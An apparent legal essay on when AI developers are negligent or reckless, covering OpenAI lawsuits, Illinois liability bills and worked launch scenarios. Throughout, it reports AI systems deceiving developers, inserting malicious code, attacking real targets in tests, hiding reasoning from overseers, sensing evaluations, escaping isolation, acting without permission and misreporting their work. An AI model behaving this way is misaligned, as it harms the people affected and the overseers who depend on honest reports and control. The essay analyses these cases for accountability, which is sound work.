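A California judge has combined many of the private suits into one proceeding. The *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026) found the cases complex and suitable for coordination. OpenAI's companies and Altman supported the request, while two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. The order is procedural and does not decide whether anyone was at fault. With the suits combined, a single decision, such as one about access to OpenAI's internal messages, could affect many plaintiffs.

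Even a ruling on whether to dismiss a claim would not settle the facts, because the judge would take the allegations as true, as the judge did in the Boeing shareholders' case. If a Florida judge let Count VI proceed, the ruling would mean that overruling safety staff to beat a competitor could amount to gross negligence, but not that Altman did so.

Florida's attorney general also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, accusing the company of facilitating the university shooting, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. If he prosecuted an offense that required actual awareness, he would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone whose knowledge legally counts as OpenAI's had recognized the danger, not just that the company "should have been aware" of it.

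## When would deploying a model after a worrying evaluation be reckless?

Anyone trying to prove that an AI developer recognized a danger will look first at the developer's own tests. Before a launch, the large developers run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model deceives people, exceeds its authority or pursues aims its developer did not intend. A bad result is a more precise warning than most engineers can give because it includes a failure rate, which Roger Boisjoly did not have for the *Challenger*'s seals. But the rate describes behavior in a test, and executives must judge what it implies for customers when they decide whether to launch.

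### What a failure rate means

Researchers typically give the model a task and some tools, put a temptation or an obstacle in its way, and repeat the scenario many times. If the model misbehaves in some runs, they know that it can behave this way and roughly what triggers it. That knowledge weakens a defense the developer might raise. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a "responsibility gap" that opens when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions and does something criminal. The agent cannot have a guilty mind, and the developer can say that nobody could have predicted what it would do. A developer that has watched its agent exceed its authority in testing can no longer say that the behavior was unforeseeable, even though it still can't predict which customer will be harmed.

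It is much harder to tell how often the behavior will occur in real use. Researchers choose scenarios that are likely to bring out bad behavior, since they would learn little from runs in which nothing happened. On July 28, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, or about 8 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. That rate doesn't show how often customers' tasks would end in an attack, because every run used the same challenge and a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from an OpenAI model whose misuse filters were switched off. Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’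 during cyber testing*. Still, the targets were real, so an executive could not dismiss the result as something that happens only in simulations.

Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing group Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it detects the test, and will behave worse in real use. Reading Astra's reasoning may not reveal whether this happened because, according to the AI news site Transformer, the model can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

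Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves only because it treats the scenario as a game. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, creating fake identities to deceive software developers and inserting malicious code into their projects. The model often appeared to recognize that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, found the attacks concerning anyway because "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real" (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

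Two evaluations of the same model can give different impressions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that imitated the conditions of the attack on Hugging Face, misbehavior fell from 55.4 percent of runs to zero. In more realistic work environments, it fell only by a factor of two or three. An executive who saw only the first comparison could honestly believe that the problem was gone.

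Developers can narrow the gap between tests and real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes taking the openings of recent conversations with real users and having an unreleased model write the next reply. Researchers check those replies for misbehavior and estimate how common each kind will be after release, then check their estimates against live traffic. The method probably works less well for agents, whose worst mistakes may come hours into a task instead of in the next reply. But a developer that has such a tool and doesn't use it will find it harder to claim that it couldn't have known how its model would behave.

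### Three decisions about worrying results

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mostly about tone. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and afterward said that this was "the wrong call".

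The ratings were poor evidence of safety because people tend to like flattery. User ratings may even have caused the problem, because the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI thinks this signal helped weaken the one that had kept flattery in check.

On OpenAI's account, the launch looks negligent at worst. A tester who feels that a chatbot's tone is off is not warning about suicide, so an executive who overrules that tester is not obviously aware of a risk of injury. That would change if somebody had connected the testers' unease with the company's research on emotional reliance, which was already under way. OpenAI wrote its explanation a week after the launch and chose what to include, so a plaintiff would want the messages staff exchanged before April 25.

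OpenAI's explanation may matter more to later cases. It said that until then it had used its evaluations of deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to block launches over deception and similar faults, even when other measurements looked good. Knowingly breaking that promise would count against OpenAI, as would breaking any of its other safety rules.

Anthropic received a more direct warning the same spring, when Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to customers or inside the company. Apollo had tested the model and found that it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic changed the model before releasing it in May 2025, and published Apollo's advice in its safety report. The advice proves that Anthropic knew about the early version's faults, but it is much weaker evidence about the model customers received, just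 as the warnings about the *Titan*'s first hull are weak evidence about its second. If the released model had gone on to hurt someone through similar deception, a court would want to know what evidence Anthropic had that its changes had worked.

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex that October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

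The decision to hold back the model came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. This is good evidence that a developer can hold back a finished model despite commercial pressure. A rival that released a model with similar results could hardly argue that nobody in the industry would have waited. If OpenAI later released such a model itself, it could hardly argue that it didn't know what the results meant. This creates a slightly perverse incentive, because being careful now makes any later carelessness look worse, but the company can avoid the problem by continuing to be careful.

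### An invented launch

Suppose a developer has built an agent for office work, which some hospitals will use. In 1 of every 200 test runs, it exceeds its authority, for instance by changing a record without asking. Customers will run it about 10 million times a month. The developer's researchers think the rate of unauthorized acts in real use may be as high as in the tests or 100 times lower. They estimate that 1 in 10,000 of these acts will do serious harm, meaning death or grave injury, perhaps by altering a drug order. Fixing the fault would take four weeks and cost $20 million, mostly in lost sales.

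10,000,000 ÷ 200 ÷ 10,000 = 5 serious harms a month (as bad as the tests)

5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 serious harms a month (100 times milder)

The low estimate is one serious harm every twenty months on average. If the harms are independent, the chance of at least one in the first month is about 5 percent on the low estimate and over 99 percent on the high one. Under the Colorado Supreme Court's approach to small chances of death, even 5 percent is probably substantial, at least if the court looks at the whole release rather than a single run, which has at most a 1 in 2 million chance of ending in serious harm.

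Whether the risk is justified depends heavily on which estimate is right. If one treats each serious harm as a death, and uses the $9.1 million that Viscusi put on a life, the expected harm in the first month is:

5 × $9.1 million = $45.5 million (high estimate)

0.05 × $9.1 million ≈ $0.5 million (low estimate)

Under Learned Hand's formula, a four-week delay is worth its $20 million cost on the high estimate but not on the low one. If the two estimates are equally likely, the expected harm is about $23 million, only slightly more than the cost of waiting. A developer that launched now and installed the fix a month later would be negligent by a small margin, far short of the gross deviation that the Model Penal Code requires. If it never installed the fix, the expected harm over a year would be about $276 million, and the decision would look much worse.

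The developer also has cheaper options than a four-week delay, such as making the agent ask before changing anything in a patient's record. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) contrasts agents that copy their users' attitudes to risk with agents whose attitudes the developer sets or tightly limits. If the developer can control how readily its agent acts without permission, that setting is rather like the heater's $5 cut-off switch.

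It could also run a trial to find out which estimate is right. A trial with 1 percent of the expected use for one week would involve about 25,000 runs. The agent should exceed its authority about 125 times if real use is as bad as the tests, but only once or twice if the rate is 100 times lower. Even at the higher rate, the chance of a serious harm during the trial would be about 1 in 80, and the developer could lower it by leaving out the hospitals. Refusing the trial is harder to defend than refusing the delay, because the developer would learn a lot for very little money.

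### Six versions of the decision

In each version below, the chief executive approves the launch, and a patient later dies because the agent changed a drug order without permission. She is senior enough for her state of mind to count as the firm's under all the usual rules. The answers for Texas and California use those states' tests for gross negligence. The California answers also use the state's test for malice, which a plaintiff must prove to get punitive damages.

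| What happened before the launch | Model Penal Code | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | Negligent, perhaps criminally | Not grossly negligent | Probably grossly negligent, but no malice |
| She misread the result | Negligent, and criminally so if the mistake was glaring | Not grossly negligent | Grossly negligent only if the mistake was glaring, and no malice |
| The result never reached her | Not reckless | Not grossly negligent | Arguably grossly negligent, but no malice |
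| She discounted it for stated reasons | Probably not reckless | Probably not grossly negligent | Negligent at most, if the reasons were respectable |
| Her staff fixed and retested the model | Not reckless | Not grossly negligent | Neither grossly negligent nor malicious |
| She accepted it and launched to keep the date | Reckless | Grossly negligent | Grossly negligent, and probably malicious |

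#### Nobody ran the test

An executive who never thought of the danger is not reckless under Texas law or the Code's definition, because she did not consciously disregard it. California's definition does not excuse her, because it depends on how far her conduct fell below what is ordinary, and testing is now ordinary among the large developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. A small company that only adapts another company's model might have a better excuse.

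By late 2026, however, few executives could plausibly say that the possibility had never occurred to them. General news about agents misbehaving doesn't prove that an executive suspected her own agent, but a bad result for the previous version might, and so might an email canceling the test because a failure would delay the launch. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating new risks. If she avoided the test because she feared liability, she resembles the heater owner who canceled his test because he feared the result.

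#### She misread the result

Suppose the report on her desk gives the agent's compliance rate as 99.5 percent. She thinks this is excellent and doesn't work out that, over 10 million runs, the agent would fail to comply 50,000 times. She missed the risk even though she had all the facts, as Thiokol's managers may have done with the flight records. A civil court following section 500 of the Restatement could still find her reckless.

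The mistake is easy to make, which helps her in California, but a jury may expect the head of an AI company to know better than most people what a small failure rate means at scale. If "up to five serious harms a month" appeared on the report's first page, or if a researcher explained the arithmetic to her, misreading the estimate would no longer be a plausible explanation, and she would need to show that she disbelieved it.

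#### The result never reached her

Here the evaluation team files its report, and a manager passes on only the words "testing complete". The chief executive does not know of any particular danger, and the researchers who do know did not choose to launch. The manager matters most, because he may have been reckless himself if he understood the result and could have stopped the launch. In that case he would be like the heater company's team lead, whose recklessness counts as the firm's under the federal rule but usually not under the Code. But he may simply have thought that somebody else was sending the details.

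California's test for gross negligence is easier for a plaintiff to meet, because it doesn't require any one person to have known everything. A company that tests its AI agent for dangerous behavior but has no way to get the results to the person who approves the launch has arguably failed to take even slight care. The plaintiff still could not obtain punitive damages without a guilty managing agent, but a chief executive who had told staff to send her only good news would qualify.

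OpenAI evidently has a way to get worrying test results to its leaders. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The company deserves credit for this, but its leaders would also find it harder in a future case to say that such results don't reach them.

#### She discounted it for stated reasons

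This version is the hardest to classify. Suppose she writes a memo before the launch, noting that the agent in the test could not reach its supervisor, which seldom happens in a hospital. She adds that real drug orders also need a pharmacist's approval, and that the agent exceeded its authority far less often in replays of actual office tasks. She concludes that the low estimate is about right. If she honestly believes this, she is like the prison officials in *Farmer*, who were entitled to be wrong about the danger. Launching was also reasonable on the low estimate.

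Her reasons have to support her conclusion, though. People often discount a result because the agent could tell it was being tested, but if the agent restrains itself when it detects a test, real use could be even worse than the high estimate. She would need some evidence that the agent misbehaves more when it detects a test, such as a comparison between runs in which it mentioned being tested and runs in which it didn't.

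The memo is also weak if it just picks the lowest number in the researchers' range. She then knows she is unsure how dangerous the agent is, and on Simons's suggestion that could count as awareness of a substantial risk. Jurors would probably want to know why she refused a week-long trial that could have settled the question. She may only have been overconfident if she refused because she was sure of her reasons, but if a researcher proposed the trial and she replied that a bad result would be awkward, the memo begins to look like a pretext.

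#### Her staff fixed and retested the model

A developer that spends the $20 million and checks the result has responded to the risk, so it has not disregarded it. It could still be negligent, because a short retest proves little. If the fix did nothing at all, the chance that the agent would pass 200 new runs without a lapse is:

(199 ÷ 200)^200 ≈ 37 percent

After 600 clean runs, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Those runs should also use new scenarios, because if the developer trained the agent on the situations in the original test, a perfect score may show only that the agent has learned to handle them. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gives reason for this caution, since the improvement was total in a test resembling a known incident but much smaller elsewhere.

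An executive who relies in good faith on a weak retest is not reckless. But she cannot claim good faith if she knows that the fix taught the agent to pass the test without changing how it behaves. She would then have obtained a clean result the way Pentalpha obtained its legal opinion, by making sure that it could not reveal the problem.

#### She accepted it and launched anyway

In the last version, the chief executive reads the report, agrees that real use will probably be as bad as the tests, and launches because a rival will announce an agent next week. She has no plan to install the fix before the next version of the agent comes out. She is reckless under the Code, and she faces a manslaughter charge if prosecutors can prove it. On a literal reading of the Code, she may have killed knowingly, since she was practically certain that somebody would die. A court would probably resist that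 conclusion, because almost anyone who runs a large enough enterprise can predict some deaths.

Her lawyers could point to the $20 million, which is a real cost, but the public would lose much less from the delay than the company would. Most of that money is sales, and many of the customers she would have lost for a month would have bought the rival's agent instead. She also could have launched on time with the agent barred from hospital records. That precaution would have cost little, so omitting it is better evidence of indifference than her refusal to wait.

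The answer could change if she had taken such precautions and believed that they would remove most of the danger. It could also change if the hospitals' existing system was making more fatal errors than the agent would, because launching might then have been the safer choice, much like the surgeon's dangerous operation. She would have to show that this was her reason for launching, and an email about the rival's announcement would make that difficult.

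A Texas plaintiff would have a strong case if the executive accepted the high estimate, since several deaths a month is clearly a "likelihood of serious injury." If the executive accepted the low estimate, the company could argue that a 5 percent chance of one serious harm in a month is a remote possibility. California's requirement of "despicable" conduct adds little protection for an executive who expected patients to die and deployed the model anyway to meet a launch date.

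### Learning of the danger after release

Keeping the agent on the market is a new decision, as it was with ChatGPT after the Raine family sued. A jury can judge that decision by what the developer's leaders have learned since the launch.

At 10 million runs a month, the agent will exceed its authority more than 1,600 times a day if the high estimate is right and about 17 times a day if the low one is. If the developer monitors its agent at all well, the executive who relied on the low estimate will know within a day or two whether she was right, and her memo protects her for only about that long.

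Injuries are also informative, especially early ones. Suppose she had thought the two estimates equally likely, and a patient dies in the first week. The chance of at least one serious harm in that week is about 71 percent on the high estimate and 1.2 percent on the low one. The probability that the high estimate is right is now:

0.71 ÷ (0.71 + 0.012) ≈ 98 percent

The calculation is only as reliable as the two estimates, and she would first have to find out whether the agent caused the death. But she could no longer say that the low estimate was as likely as the high one. If she understood this and left the agent running unchanged, her position would be much like that of the executive who overrode the result.

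A careless launch is much easier to defend if the developer withdraws the model promptly than if it delays for weeks. OpenAI's response to the flattering update shows how fast a developer can act. OpenAI says it finished the release on a Friday and could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day because it wanted to keep the service stable.

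Withdrawing the agent can cause harm that delaying its launch would not. If hospitals have come to rely on it, switching it off overnight could hurt patients too. This may justify a gradual withdrawal, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because the developer can immediately require the agent to ask permission before it changes a drug order.

GPT-6 Astra raises the same question about a real product. Jackson reports that AISI found Astra made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI published the finding on September 28, 2026, when Astra was already on sale and the same day OpenAI confirmed it would not release the successor. The attacks happened in simulations, so OpenAI could reasonably doubt that customers would see anything similar. But ignoring the finding would have been unreasonable, because it came from an expert outsider and identified a specific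 danger. Whether keeping Astra on sale was careful, negligent or reckless would depend on what OpenAI did to check the model's behavior in real use, and on what its leaders believed after seeing the results.

The question also applies to use inside the company, where developers use models before customers do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. Those precautions are evidence that its managers knew about the danger and took it seriously. If the company let the new requirements lapse and an agent escaped again, its lawyers could not describe the escape as unexpected.

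## Should AI developers be liable only when they are reckless?

If an escaped agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital doesn't have to prove that the developer expected the escape. Negligence is enough for compensation, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, an Illinois state senator, filed a bill that would have made developers liable for the worst harms only if they had been at least reckless. OpenAI supported the bill for a time.

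### Cunningham's bill

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not "intentionally or recklessly cause". To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments at release.

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have contributed to it, either through someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

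These thresholds have the odd effect that a developer can owe less for causing more harm. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an agent that destroys other companies' equipment. The developer owes $900 million if the damage comes to $900 million, but nothing if it comes to $1 billion and nobody was reckless. The bill also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer could argue for adding up separate injuries. If that argument succeeded, an injury to the hundredth victim of an agent's crimes would end the claims of the other ninety-nine.

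SB 3444 does not define "recklessly", although the definition would decide many cases. A developer whose executives never noticed an obvious danger would keep its protection under the Model Penal Code's definition, but would lose it under section 500 of the Restatement if the executives already had the facts that made the danger obvious. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to foresee a hundred deaths or only one.

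A developer with a similar safety protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety and security requirements for AI models, signing an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models, or complying with another state's similar framework. A developer that took either of the first two routes would "be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains both the duty to publish and the condition about recklessness. Read literally, this wording might protect even a reckless developer that had signed a federal agreement. A court would probably reject that reading because a state of mind isn't something a developer can comply with, but a developer could still make the argument.

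Critics objected mainly to how little the developer had to do in return. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said that it offered nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. She added that intent would be very hard to prove. Recklessness would be easier to prove, but victims would still need evidence of what particular people at the company knew.

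OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (quoted from a Transformer report in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national standards and had said nothing about the safe harbor. This is a strange account of the bill, because the safe harbor is its only incentive for developers to publish anything, and without it the bill would require almost nothing of them.

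The Illinois General Assembly's official record for *SB3444* (2026) shows no vote. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

### What Illinois enacted instead

In April Anthropic was backing a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have forbidden large developers to use or deploy a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The bill defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The ban resembles a negligence standard because it depends on whether the risk was unreasonable and foreseeable, not on whether anyone at the company had noticed it. It would also have covered use inside the company.

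The same bill applies recklessness to a chatbot's behavior, which is unusual. Large chatbot providers would have to plan for the risk that a chatbot treats a child in a way that would count as intentional or reckless harm if a person did it. Nobody would therefore have to work out what the company's executives were thinking.

SB 3261 developed into SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves out the ban on unreasonable risk and the plans for protecting children. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for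 each later one, and only the attorney general can seek it.

Private citizens cannot sue over a violation of SB 315, but the text preserves their "rights or remedies under existing law". Someone injured by a model in Illinois can therefore still sue for ordinary negligence.

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would also protect developers that were not reckless. Under the text on congress.wiki, developers would be immune from suits over errors an AI product makes while a professional, such as a doctor, uses it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the product's known limitations and failure modes, and would lose its immunity for reckless or willful misconduct. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction.

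The RISE Act is easier to defend than SB 3444 because a doctor can check the product's advice, and an injured patient may be able to sue the doctor for malpractice. When an agent acts with no meaningful human intervention, the developer may be the only party to sue.

### Why protect a developer that was not reckless?

One argument for a recklessness threshold is that negligence by AI developers is hard to judge. Jurors must decide, with hindsight, what a reasonable developer would have done, while researchers still disagree about what a failure rate in testing implies for real use. A mistaken verdict could ruin a company that had made an honest error, and fear of such a verdict might keep a valuable model from people it would have helped. OpenAI made a similar point about access in April, saying that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting the technology reach people and businesses.

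These are real concerns, but a recklessness threshold is a clumsy way to address them. Scientific uncertainty already helps defendants in negligence suits, because missing a danger that nobody could have foreseen isn't negligent. Hindsight can distort findings of recklessness as well as negligence. A legislature that fears ruinous verdicts could cap damages or require insurance, and victims would still get something. SB 3444 would leave victims with nothing from a developer that was merely careless, but only when there were a great many victims or their losses were enormous.

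### Negligence and benefits to outsiders

Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it covers so many kinds of carelessness. Product liability, the law of defective goods, generally applies to things that companies sell or distribute commercially, so it would miss many cases in which an agent escapes during internal testing, someone steals a poorly guarded model, or a developer gives a model away for anyone to download. The duty to take reasonable care covers all these cases. It also applies to a developer that carelessly gives a dangerous model to the wrong customer, even if the model works as intended.

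His other main argument concerns benefits to people who never pay the developer. Suppose that a model finds flaws in software. Releasing it would earn the developer $50 million and save outsiders $500 million by helping them repair their systems. Criminals would also use it to do $100 million of damage, however careful the developer was. Society would be better off with the model:

$50 million + $500 million − $100 million = $450 million

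Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the $100 million of damage even though it had taken care. It would lose $50 million by releasing the model, so it would choose not to. Under a negligence rule, it would release the model and take reasonable precautions.

This is a good argument for preferring negligence to strict liability, but not for requiring recklessness. A careful developer pays nothing under either a negligence or a recklessness rule, so the outsiders get their $500 million of benefits either way. A recklessness threshold only adds protection for careless developers.

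Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law has gaps. It seldom requires care to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm, so a developer might owe nothing if its carelessly built sales agent defrauded a customer. He wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He would also let jurors infer carelessness from a model's behavior alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. This would help families who can't afford to hire experts to study the company's methods. But the inference is weak if the failure is extremely rare, because even a very careful developer can't prevent every failure.

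### Strict liability and losses to outsiders

Weil would hold developers liable for some harms without proof of negligence. He argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts examine too little of what a developer does in negligence suits. The plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil writes that declining to build or deploy the system does not count as one.

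If outsiders gained nothing in the example of the software model and the other figures stayed the same, its release would earn the developer $50 million and cost everyone else $100 million, so society would lose $50 million. If Weil is right about the law, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution could still release the model without having to compensate the victims. Strict liability would stop the release because the developer would have to pay for the harm.

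Courts may be less restrictive than this suggests. Delaying a launch to repair a known fault is an ordinary precaution, and Ramakrishnan thinks that entrusting a dangerous model to someone can itself be negligent. Still, a plaintiff would struggle to persuade a judge that an entire product should never have existed.

Neither example shows which rule is better in general. If outsiders gain much more from AI models than they lose, strict liability will keep too many good models off the market. Strict liability looks better for models whose worst accidents would harm outsiders and whose benefits go mostly to paying customers, because the developer can raise its price to cover the risk.

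Courts could adopt strict liability without new legislation by treating the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. That category covers uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. A court might hesitate to include AI in general, since more than a billion people use it. An experiment with an agent whose safeguards the developer has removed fits the category better.

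### One developer under each rule

Suppose that a developer's agent has a 1 percent chance of breaking out of its test environment and shutting down hospitals and power stations, which would cause $10 billion of harm. Stronger isolation would prevent this and cost $20 million. The developer honestly never noticed the danger and leaves the isolation out. The expected harm is:

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

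That is five times the cost of the precaution, so omitting it is negligent under Learned Hand's formula if the danger was foreseeable. The table shows who bears the $10 billion if the accident happens and the developer can pay. The last column covers a different case, in which a senior executive knew of the danger.

| Rule | Ordinary tests would have revealed the danger | No test then available would have revealed it | An executive knew and went ahead |
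|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness (Model Penal Code) | Victims | Victims | Developer, if a 1 percent risk counts as substantial |
| Recklessness (Restatement, section 500) | Victims, unless the developer already had facts that made the danger obvious | Victims | Developer, probably |
| Negligence | Developer | Victims | Developer |
| Strict liability | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The rules also differ in what they encourage the developer to find out. Suppose that a $2 million study would have revealed the danger. The developer's expected costs are:

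$2 million + $20 million = $22 million (run the study and fix the fault)

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million (skip the study, under negligence or strict liability)

$0 (skip the study, under a recklessness rule)

The developer saves $78 million by checking for the danger under negligence or strict liability, but under a recklessness rule it saves $22 million by not checking. Once it knows of the danger, it must either pay for the isolation or risk a $10 billion judgment. A recklessness rule therefore strengthens the incentive Viscusi described for firms not to document risks.

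An executive who made this calculation about a particular danger would already be aware of that danger, but a recklessness rule also rewards companies that simply keep their testing budgets small.

Strict liability gives AI developers more reason than negligence does to look for dangers that ordinary tests would miss. A developer that runs the same tests as its rivals will usually satisfy a negligence standard, so it has little legal reason to invent better ones. Under strict liability, it must pay for harm from the dangers those tests miss. An unfavorable study also hurts the company less in court under strict liability, since the company would owe compensation even without the study. Victims could still use the study to show that the model caused their injuries, or that executives were reckless and the company should owe punitive damages.

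All these figures assume that the developer can pay. If it can't, even strict liability may not persuade it to spend $20 million on isolation. Ignoring the cost of the study, the developer needs to have at least this much to lose:

$20 million ÷ 0.01 = $2 billion

A company worth less than that would do better financially to skip the precaution and go bankrupt if the accident happened. Weil therefore wants legislatures to require liability insurance for advanced systems. An insurer that stood to lose $10 billion would charge a much lower premium for the agent with the stronger isolation, and would probably insist on seeing the test results first.

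Insurance can't cover the largest catastrophes, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil's answer is to charge developers for those risks early, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that have the same causes. Suppose that a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which no company could pay, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $5 million accident. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive award after the small accident would have to be:

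($1 trillion ÷ 10,000) ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

Existing law would not allow such an award. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so courts could not impose them on a developer that never noticed the fault, and Weil finds no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened. The award would also be 200 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court has suggested that the Constitution seldom permits even ten times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change the law. He also concedes that such awards could encourage developers to eliminate the small accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe.

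Because the threat of liability can still discourage research into risks, Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers do this research properly. SB 315 takes a step in this direction, but its auditors will check only whether a company has met the law's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the company wrote itself.

Another part of SB 315 may affect lawsuits more. Under the Senate's text, a large developer must let safety staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Directors who receive such a report and do nothing will find it harder to claim that they were merely careless.
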